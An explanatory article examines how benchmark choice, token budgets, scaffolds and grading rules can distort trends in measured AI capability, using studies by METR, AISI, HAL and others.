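Benchmark makers choose questions that distinguish between the models available at the time. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, many new benchmarks concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which reasoning models do best. Lewis argues that this may have made the index favour the newest models' strengths. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average, which would fit this explanation.

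METR's original suite has a similar join, between tasks that take a few seconds and much longer ones. A long task is like a series of short steps that must all succeed. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten steps in a row rises from 35% to 60%. Long tasks may therefore separate models more sharply than short ones, and steady improvement would seem to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. Lewis concludes that the 2024 bends in both series might come from the same kind of artefact, so their agreement is weak evidence of a real acceleration. The two series are also not fully independent, because METR's time horizons are now one of the index's 59 benchmarks.

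Steep slopes alone should not distort the index, because the formula estimates each benchmark's slope and accounts for it. They could distort METR's curve more easily, because it uses one slope for all the tasks a model attempts. Newer benchmarks may measure a different mix of skills, which would be a more serious problem for the index.

Ho and colleagues checked for a related distortion by comparing benchmarks on which major developers had published results with those on which they had not. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference that equals less than three months of progress and could be due to chance. This is some evidence against developers gaming the tests, but it doesn't rule out a shift in subject matter that affects both groups.

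A shift towards reasoning could also be correct, as Lewis allows. If harder work requires more reasoning, an index of capability should give reasoning more weight at higher levels. One proposed test is to estimate each model's capability using only benchmarks that existed before its release, so that nobody could have designed them around it. Lewis expects the acceleration to weaken only slightly under this test, but would not take that as proof that it is real, since older benchmarks can share the same faults. If the acceleration disappeared, however, that would be strong evidence that the choice of benchmarks had produced it.

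## When evaluators try harder

A model's score also depends on elicitation effort, which includes tokens, attempts, reasoning settings, time limits, prompts and staff hours. If newer models get more effort than older ones did, the measured trend is too steep. But giving every model the same small budget can hide progress, because newer models often make better use of a large one.

### Why effort tends to grow

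Evaluators have raised token budgets quickly. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early scaffold for FrontierMath allowed 100,000 tokens, and that a budget of 1 million later became common. The study itself, done for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), allowed 10 million. METR once capped its runs at 2 million tokens. METR's David Rein said on the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that by September 2025 the limit was about 8 million.

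Agents need larger token budgets for longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compares 289 software and cybersecurity tasks by the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve each one. Agents typically need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human one minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. With a fixed budget, they therefore run out of tokens on the longest tasks first. In one AISI test, a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

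Other kinds of effort can also grow over time. Many newer models have reasoning settings that older ones lacked, and an evaluator can try several. Staff also gain experience with each model that may help them evaluate the next. For example, METR first runs each new model on a small development set of tasks, where staff choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability.

### Ten years of gains in document search

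Research on document search shows how unequal effort can make a field appear to advance. To test a new way of ranking documents, researchers compare it with a baseline, an existing method that they run on the same queries. They have much more reason to tune their own method than to tune the baseline.

*Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, 2009) collected results from 108 papers presented at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Many papers reported significant gains over their baselines, yet scores on the field's standard task showed no upward trend. On one widely used collection of documents and queries, the free search system Terrier scored 0.248 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only four of the results published since Terrier's release in 2005 were better.

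Suppose ten papers each report a 5% gain. If each method improves on the one before, the total gain is 63%. If all ten start from the same old baseline and their improvements don't work in combination, the best method is only 5% better than that baseline. Readers could easily confuse the two cases, because the 108 papers used 83 different test collections and few compared their scores with the best earlier results.

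To check the conclusion, Armstrong, Moffat and Webber ran five public search systems, in 17 configurations, on nine collections from 1994 to 2005. They used the results as a common baseline for comparing the systems that research groups had entered in annual competitions over those years. Neither the typical entries nor the best ones had improved overall.

The survey did show steady improvement on another task, finding the key web pages on a topic, so its method could detect progress. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) also showed that the survey's charts mixed short queries with longer, more detailed ones, which usually score highest. Among short queries alone, several published results beat the best original competition score, and on two of the collections most did. The field had therefore stagnated less than the charts suggested, though Kharazmi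 and colleagues agreed that weak baselines were common.

They remained common. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, reviewed 109 papers from 2005 to 2018 that used the same collection, and again found no upward trend. In 60% of the papers, the best result was below that of a standard method with default settings. Yang and colleagues then added five newer neural-network models to a well-tuned baseline. One raised the score significantly, from 0.303 to 0.315, while the other four made no significant difference.

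### Equal tuning for old and new methods

In metric learning, researchers train a neural network to represent similar images by nearby points, so that a program can find, for example, other photographs of the same species of bird. Many papers reported that their methods were more than twice as accurate as the contrastive loss, a training formula from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested the contrastive loss and 13 other methods under equal conditions.

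Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network, the same image processing and 50 rounds of automatic search for its best settings. They chose the settings using images outside the test set, which many earlier papers had not done, and then trained each method ten times. The table shows how often an image's nearest neighbor belonged to the same class.

| Images | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best method from 2016 or later |
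|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products sold online | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The newer methods had made a little progress on cars and products and none on birds. Some of the low scores for the old methods seem to have come from a 2016 paper that implemented them badly. It used only half as many pairs of images as there were images in each training batch, so a batch of 32 would supply 16 of its 496 possible pairs. Later papers copied the low scores instead of running the old methods again. Some also gave their own method a better network. One influential 2017 paper used a network that, before any metric learning, identified cars about ten percentage points more accurately than the one used for the competing results.

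Charts of AI capability are less exposed to this problem when an independent evaluator runs all the models. But in its 2025 study, METR put far more engineering work into testing o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet than the other models. Both came out in 2024, near the end of the series, so the extra work may have steepened the trend, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Measuring the effect of a larger budget

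McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of token budgets directly by testing six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. All the models used the same scaffold and a high reasoning setting, and each had ten runs at every task. In each run, the model could submit new answers until it ran out of tokens or began to repeat itself. In half of the runs, it received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct.

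| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

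On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference, so rising budgets would hardly affect a series based on it. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are less reassuring, because they start from budgets that are already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

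AISI has also measured how time horizons change with the token budget. On its cybersecurity tasks, the 80% horizon of one recent model rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. The horizon became about six times as long with 20 times the budget, or about 0.6 horizon doublings for each doubling of the budget.

A tenfold larger budget, or 3.32 doublings, would therefore add about two doublings to this model's horizon, if the gain is spread evenly. AISI had estimated that horizons on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months at a budget of 2.5 million tokens, so the larger budget adds as much as about nine months of progress. If an evaluator raises the budget from 2.5 million to 25 million tokens over a year and doesn't retest the older models, the chart will show about 4.5 doublings for the year instead of 2.6, and the doubling time will appear to be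 2.6 months instead of 4.7.

METR's chart should be less sensitive to the token budget, because METR tries to give each model enough tokens for its performance to level off. After that point, a tenfold increase in tokens adds very little. METR checks after the runs whether the budget was sufficient, although it acknowledged that it might have stopped GPT-5 too early.

### When the same budget hides progress

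Giving every model the same budget removes this source of drift, but the slope still depends on the budget the evaluator chooses. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in cybersecurity horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A difference that large would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9.

Both slopes are correct for their budgets, but an evaluator who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do with the newest models would miss much of the progress by testing with 2.5 million tokens. Frontier models have a horizon of about two hours with that budget and 14 hours with 50 million tokens.

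AISI has kept the lower limit for some estimates because, without it, the latest models pass so many tasks that their horizons cannot be calculated. The limit keeps scores in a range where the tests can still distinguish between models, but it understates what the models can do.

### More attempts can flatten a trend

An evaluator can use a larger token budget for one long run or for several separate ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten shorter runs with the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. The average success rate rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath.

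Splitting the budget tended to help newer models less on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. If an evaluator switched from one run to ten partway through a series and kept the total budget the same, the later models' scores would usually still rise, but by less than a test on the older models would suggest. These patterns come from only six models, so they are a rough guide.

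Feedback between attempts also affects success rates. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers doubled the success rate when the software showed models whether each answer was correct, but raised it by only 39% when it didn't. This feedback is realistic for a programmer who can run the code, but less so for someone asking a question that nobody has answered.

### Is higher spending driving the time-horizon trend?

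If longer runs give better results, the rise in METR's time horizons could come partly from spending more on each task. Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), argues that it does. By Ord's figures, the tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold in seven years, while the models became about 4,000 times larger.

Ord asked METR for its costs, but METR explained that its total spending would be misleading. Its headline figures are meant to show the best performance a model can reach regardless of cost, so METR sometimes keeps running a model long after its results have levelled off. Ord instead used a METR chart of the time horizon each model reached at different spending limits, and divided each limit by the corresponding horizon to get an hourly cost.

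At their most economical points, o3 did an hour of human work for about $40 and Grok 4 for about 40 cents, compared with $120 for a human engineer. But o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of about 1.5 hours, and models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that METR's trend depends partly on an unsustainable increase in spending. But the chart covered few models, and the prices for o3 and GPT-5 were METR's estimates, which Ord thought might be several times too high.

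The disagreement is partly about what to hold fixed. Suppose a human costs $100 an hour and two models come out 14 months apart.

| Spending limit per task | Older model's horizon | Newer model's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| $10 | 45 minutes | 2 hours |
| No limit | 1 hour | 8 hours |

With no limit on spending, the horizon doubles three times in 14 months, or about once every 4.7 months. At a fixed cost of $2.50, it doubles only once in that time. If an employer instead fixes the cost at 5% of what a human would charge for the same task, the budget is $2.50 for a 30-minute task and $10 for a two-hour task. The horizon then rises from 30 minutes to two hours, doubling every seven months.

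Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that the right measure for Ord's concern is an AI's cost as a share of what a human would cost for the same task. A four-hour task takes a person more paid time than a one-hour task, so it isn't surprising that an AI agent uses more tokens on it. The trend is unsustainable only if models reach longer horizons by spending a growing share of the human cost. The post uses invented data, but a follow-up analysis on the same blog tests the argument with METR's results. It found that successful runs near the 50% horizon of current frontier models cost roughly 3% of the human price, and that this share had not risen over time.

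The follow-up analysis also explains why Ord's hourly costs may be too high. Ord divided the spending limit by the model's horizon, but the limit has to be high enough for tasks much longer than the horizon, because successes on those tasks help determine the horizon. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method requires a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

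Looking only at successful runs could make AI seem cheaper than it is, since models may succeed mainly on the easier and cheaper tasks of a given length. A more convincing test in the same analysis counts a success as a failure if it costs more than a set share of the human price. The doubling time since 2024 stayed between 3.0 and 3.3 months with limits from a quarter down to one thirty-second of that price, and with no limit. The costs are estimates based on token counts and list prices, but an error would have to grow over time to change this result much. Higher spending relative to humans therefore doesn't seem to explain the recent trend, although the cost of each task has risen as the tasks have become longer.

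METR's view was similar before Ord's essay appeared. In the AXRP interview, Rein estimated that even at the 8-million-token limit, an AI agent's work on METR's longer tasks cost at most a tenth of what an expert would charge. But Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive and wanted METR to measure cost and success together. The Decoder reports that METR has since introduced an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a human gives better returns than an AI agent. METR first measured it on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where it could compare the cost of each improvement by humans and AI.

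### Why evaluators seldom retest old models

The simplest way to check for uneven effort is to retest old models with the new budgets and settings, but evaluators have little incentive to do it. METR has a small staff and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. One evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, and staff have to restart some of them when the software or a task breaks. Larger budgets make retesting more expensive. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, one model's runs on SWE-Bench Pro would have used 30 billion tokens in total if each had used its full budget of 30 million.

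That study is the best available retest because it tested the older models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, with the same large budgets as their successors. On FrontierMath, the older models' scores levelled off earlier as the budget grew, while newer models generally kept improving. Larger budgets alone therefore don't explain the newer models' lead. Across the five benchmarks and AISI's cybersecurity tasks, newer models also solved a larger share of tasks in at least two separate runs.

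McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range, which would show how much models gain from extra tokens and whether the gain differs between old and new models. But the oldest model in their main experiment dates from May 2025, so the results can't show how much GPT-4 or the first reasoning models would gain from the same treatment.

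## When the software around the model changes

Two evaluators can get different scores from the same model if they run it in different scaffolds, even with equal token budgets. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one coding scaffold and 2.6 million in another. Scaffolds also improve over the years, usually at the same time as the models, so gains from a better scaffold can look like gains from a better model on a chart.

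### What happens in one run

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the bug report, some instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with text that specifies an action, such as a command to search the code. The scaffold extracts the command, runs it, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. The scaffold also determines what happens when a command is malformed or the conversation gets too long.

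METR (2026) describes four scaffolds. ReAct is just the loop above. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Triframe then takes the highest-rated action. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop with a better file-editing tool and much longer instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code also has long instructions, and its main agent can start other agents to search code or plan.

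The scaffold affects how thoroughly a model works. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of coding benchmarks, OpenAI and Anthropic models did notably better in Codex and Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that offers only a command line. They also made about 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls there as in mini-SWE-agent.

### How much the score can change

An early example comes from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on it with an early scaffold and 28.3% with one called CodeR. The early scaffold used retrieval, in which software selects relevant text and adds it to the model's prompt. A chart of the best GPT-4 score would have shown a tenfold rise without a new generation of models.

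Researchers at Princeton built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to separate such effects. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. They found that earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, which tests how well models use websites, Claude models scored higher in the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI models scored higher in SeeAct.

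HAL's results on CORE-Bench Hard show how changing the software around a model can affect a trend. The benchmark has 45 tasks in which an agent reproduces a published paper's results from its code and data. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, HAL's team first used its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and later tried Claude Code. These scores are from before the team corrected some grading errors.

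| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 42% | 78% |

From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, the score falls by nine points in CORE-Agent but rises by 36 points in Claude Code, so whether the newer model looks better or worse depends on the scaffold. The two scaffolds differ by only four tasks for Opus 4.1, which could be chance, but by 16 tasks for Opus 4.5. HAL's team is unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

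*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research and work with files. On the harder of two levels, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but by only 6 for GPT-5.5. The results contradicted Starace's prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. The 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a software defect, and counting those runs as failures shrinks the gap to 14 points. The ReAct scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference.

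Other comparisons found that the scaffold had almost no effect. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success across 642 tasks, while the choice of model explained 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. But the scaffold comparison covered only three models, and the small effect of model choice suggests that they were similar in strength.

A scaffold can also appear worse than it is because of how it interacts with the grader. On HAL's version of TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer, a general-purpose scaffold trailed one written for the benchmark by 13 points. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the grader, which ran only after a conversation formally ended. The general scaffold often failed to trigger that ending, so the grader scored only 51% of its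 runs, compared with 98% of the other scaffold's, and HAL recorded the ungraded runs as failures. When Liu graded the missing runs by the same rule, the general scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error.

### Why more tasks don't help

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used HAL's data to estimate how far a ranking of models depends on the scaffolds. For a benchmark with n tasks and s scaffolds, they define the reliability of the ranking as

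R = M / (M + T/n + S/s + E/(ns))

M is the variance in ability between models, averaged over tasks and scaffolds. T measures how much the models' relative strengths vary between tasks, S measures how much they vary between scaffolds, and E is the remaining noise. R is 1 when the ranking would be the same with any similar tasks and scaffolds, and close to 0 when it depends almost entirely on which ones the evaluator chose. A scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't affect R, because it leaves the order unchanged.

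As n grows, the terms with T and E approach zero, but S/s stays the same. On Online Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate that infinitely many tasks would raise R only from 0.148 to 0.153. Across HAL's nine benchmarks, R ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for models but was at least 0.935 for fixed pairs of a model and a scaffold. The same results can therefore rank complete systems well and the underlying models poorly.

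For a trend, even a scaffold that helps every model equally causes drift if evaluators start using it partway through the series.

### METR's bridge run between two platforms

In January 2026, METR moved its evaluations from Vivaria, a platform it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source platform from AISI. METR tested five models on both platforms with its original tasks, and three of those models on both platforms with the enlarged suite. The horizons are in minutes.

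| Model | Original tasks, Vivaria | Original tasks, Inspect | Enlarged suite, Vivaria | Enlarged suite, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

For each model, METR ran a paired t-test, which compares success rates on the same tasks and so cancels out differences in task difficulty. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria. METR concludes that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts, though it doesn't know why they did better on Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was a third longer on Inspect, but the difference in its success rates wasn't significant. METR also compared the platforms task by task and found a significant difference on only three tasks.

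METR attributes only a small share of the January changes to the platform, mainly because the horizons on the enlarged suite were nearly the same on both platforms. The new tasks added 22 minutes to o3's horizon, and the move to Inspect added only three more. On the original tasks, the move lowered o3's horizon, so it can't explain the rise. The evidence is less clear for GPT-4o, because the new platform alone lowered its horizon about as much as the new tasks alone did.

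The platform also slightly affects the slope. On the original tasks, the horizon doubles 4.97 times from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 on Vivaria and 5.49 times on Inspect. Moving both models from Vivaria to Inspect therefore shortens the doubling time between them by about 9%, entirely because GPT-4o's result is lower on Inspect.

METR also checked whether its general-purpose scaffolds were holding back newer models. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared their horizons with those from ReAct and Triframe. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed its horizon.

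The model that did almost twice as well in Claude Code as in CORE-Agent thus did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct, a far simpler scaffold. The two comparisons used different tasks, but the results fit the idea that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had become a handicap. METR suggests another reason the commercial scaffolds have no advantage on its tasks: developers design them for users who check in on the work. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help to a user who wasn't there.

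METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that may work better in Codex. The researcher who ran the comparison doubts that it would more than double the horizon. Even a doubling could substantially affect short trends, because the best horizons doubled only about 2.3 times in 2025.

### New models in new scaffolds

METR could compare its platforms because it ran the same models on both. Most agent data has no such overlap. Suppose older models in older scaffolds score 30%, and newer models in newer scaffolds score 50%. The 20-point gain could come from the models, the scaffolds, or both. To find out, an evaluator would need to test older models in newer scaffolds or newer models in older ones.

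Meng and colleagues found that these combinations are almost entirely missing from the data for METR's tasks and for SWE-bench. They put the boundary between older and newer models at September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. If we limit METR's longest tasks to a single scaffold used on both sides of the boundary, only one newer model remains, and it isn't a reasoning model. The age of the model and the age of the scaffold are nearly collinear, so a regression can estimate their combined effect but can't separate the two, even with more runs of the usual combinations.

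This matters for METR's data, where the ceiling effect described earlier doesn't fully explain the apparent shift of gains towards longer tasks. In this table, Meng and colleagues compare how fast success rates rose before and after the boundary, in percentage points a year. The last column gives the rise they would expect after the boundary if each model had a single ability score, those scores rose over time, and each task's difficulty stayed the same.

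| Human time of the task | Before | After | After, predicted from one rising ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

Progress was fastest first on tasks of one to four minutes, and later on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes. The prediction also puts the fastest progress there, but it overestimates progress on tasks of one to 15 minutes and underestimates it on the longest tasks. The gain beyond the prediction on tasks over four hours could come from the models or from their scaffolds, and METR's data can't show which.

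### A benchmark without a scaffold

To remove the scaffold from the comparison, Meng and colleagues used LiveCodeBench. They assembled results for 66 models on 1,055 problems, of which 322 are easy, 383 medium and 350 hard. The difficulty labels come from people and don't depend on how well the models did. Meng and colleagues describe the probability p that a model solves a problem by

logit p = θ − b + δ · post · hard

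The logit of p is log(p / (1 − p)), θ is the model's ability, and b is the problem's difficulty. The variable "post" is 1 for models released in or after September 2024 and 0 for older ones, and "hard" is 1 for hard problems and 0 for the rest. The last term therefore applies only when a newer model attempts a hard problem. If δ is zero, a single ability score explains the results at every level of difficulty. A positive δ means newer models solve more hard problems than their results on easier ones predict.

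Meng and colleagues' estimate of 0.40 for δ (95% interval 0.16 to 0.67) assumes that hard problems separate strong models from weak ones as sharply as other problems do. If they separate models more sharply, newer models will do especially well on hard problems simply because they are stronger. The data couldn't determine both this sharpness and δ, so Meng and colleagues fixed the sharpness at several values. Their best estimate is that hard problems separate models 0.83 times as sharply as the others, which gives a δ of 0.74. The effect would disappear only if hard problems separated models about 1.22 times as sharply.

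Allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the share of hard problems that older models solved from 3.8% to only 7.0%, well below the 27.6% that newer models solved in a single attempt. No scaffold was involved, so the gain probably comes from the models themselves, whether through reasoning training, larger size or more computation per answer.

The size of δ is less certain than its direction. The interval for δ includes zero when Meng and colleagues allow for differences between model families. Leaving out OpenAI's models lowers the estimate from 0.45 to 0.15, before a small bias correction. Meng and colleagues also tried many versions of the analysis before settling on this one.

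LiveCodeBench problems are short, fully specified and easy to check, so the result can't show how much of the progress on METR's multi-hour tasks came from better scaffolds. Meng and colleagues tried to repeat the analysis with 2025 mathematics contests, but each contest had results for at most two older models, and developers have since withdrawn the leading older models.

### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

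To compare models, evaluators often run them all in one simple scaffold. On one SWE-bench leaderboard, every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a similar default for its own tests, a plain loop with a command line and two file-editing tools. Epoch AI chose those tools partly because they had changed little over several generations of coding models.

Testing every model with the same scaffold prevents score differences caused directly by different software, but the scaffold can still suit some models better than others. If it suits older models better, it hides progress, as CORE-Agent seems to have done for Opus 4.5. Evaluators also can't keep one scaffold forever. Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. It retested key models and left results from older versions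 of the setup off its default chart, so the upgrade does not appear as a jump in capability.

The alternative is to choose a scaffold for each model, as METR does. Its early results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so testing both models in the same one of these scaffolds would put one model at a disadvantage. But choosing by model means the scaffold can change over time, and the evaluator may search harder for a good match when testing newer models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. A series that used the standard scaffold for older models and Claude Code for Opus 4.5 would overstate the improvement by up to 9.5 points.

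The two Opus models on CORE-Bench show how much the choice of policy can matter:

| Policy | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent for both | 51% | 42% | −9 points |
| Claude Code for both | 42% | 78% | +36 points |
| The better scaffold for each | 51% | 78% | +27 points |

The last row is the fairest one to use in a chart of what models can do, because HAL's team tried both models in both scaffolds, so neither model is judged by the scaffold that suits it worse. If the team had tried Claude Code only with Opus 4.5, the comparison would be less fair, but the chart would look exactly the same. When the aim is to compare the models themselves, Hardy and colleagues recommend testing the same models in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change.

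## When grading rules change

A change in grading rules can also change a score after the model has finished its work. The same output may pass or fail depending on how the grader extracts the answer, whether partial success earns credit, and what happens to a run that broke the rules. This kind of drift is often easy to measure, because an evaluator who kept the old outputs can usually grade them again under the new rule. Regrading provides a bridge run even for models that developers have withdrawn.

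### Three ways to mark one exam

Grading software can change a model's score even on MMLU, where each question has four options and one right answer. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights run by the company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three grading programs on eight models and traced the gap to the software.

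The original program, from MMLU's creators, compares only the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable as the answer. HELM, a program from Stanford University, requires the model to produce the right letter, so any other word counts as wrong. The leaderboard used a program from the research group EleutherAI, which compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their text. The prompts also differed slightly, such as in whether they named the subject of the exam.

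| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The original program and HELM differed by at most 2.4 points on each of the eight models, so replacing one with the other would hardly have affected a trend. EleutherAI's program scored LLaMA-65B about 15 points lower than the original did but Falcon-40B only three points lower, which moved Falcon-40B into first place. It also scored GPT-NeoX-20B seven points higher, while the other two programs put that model close to the 25% expected from guessing. Because the differences vary by model, adding a constant to every score can't correct for them. The gain from GPT-NeoX-20B, released in 2022, to LLaMA-65B, released in 2023, is 37 points with the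 original program and less than 16 with EleutherAI's.

EleutherAI then revised its program to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the leaderboard's models, which avoided a break between old and new scores. The version of a program can also affect scores. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a post on the leaderboard's forum, a user blamed a fault in how EleutherAI's program split text into tokens and estimated that a later version would raise LLaMA models' scores by about five points on average.

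Developers' own scores can differ from outside results for similar reasons. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes that Google's Gemini paper reported 71.8% on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, while outside researchers reported 65.2% with the same number. That 6.6-point difference is larger than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. According to Stanford CRFM, many developers published too little about their prompts for others to repeat the test.

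### All or nothing

On longer tasks, the evaluator has to decide whether to give partial credit for unfinished work. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each step right, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model will complete the task about 12% of the time (0.9^20).

| Accuracy per step | 20-step tasks completed | Number of steps completed half the time |
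|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 6.6 |
| 95% | 36% | 13.5 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |

With partial credit for each correct step, the three models score 90%, 95% and 99%, and progress looks steady. With a pass-or-fail rule, they score 12%, 36% and 82%, a rise of 24 points and then 46. If an evaluator switched from partial credit to pass-or-fail after testing the first model, scores would appear to fall from 90% for the first model to 36% for the second.

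The jump from 36% to 82% is not drift if every model faces the same rule, and it is real for anyone who needs finished tasks. But it doesn't show that the underlying skill improved as much. The last column works like a time horizon measured in steps. The horizon roughly doubles when the error rate halves from 10% to 5%, and becomes about five times as long when the error rate falls from 5% to 1%. On a logarithmic axis, horizons therefore track the error rate more evenly than pass rates on tasks of one length do. The relationship is only approximate because real agents can notice and correct mistakes.

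A pass mark can also hide progress. In November 2025, METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two programming projects that would take a skilled person more than 20 hours each, and people judged the results. The model failed all five attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had, so a pass-or-fail chart shows no difference between the two models. But one of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's attempts got notably further than GPT-5's.

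Moving the pass mark has a similar effect to changing the rule. If five attempts reach 70%, 85%, 95%, 105% and 110% of human performance, the success rate is two in five with a pass mark of 100% and three in five with a pass mark of 90%. The size of the change depends on how many results fall between the two marks, so it can differ between old and new models.

### Do abrupt gains survive a smoother score?

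Researchers long disputed the same effect in emergent abilities, which seem to be absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. Exact-match grading, for instance, gives no credit for a long sum with one wrong digit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their evidence that accuracy jumps at a certain model size while the probability that models give to the correct tokens improves smoothly. But Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some jumps could be genuine, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes.

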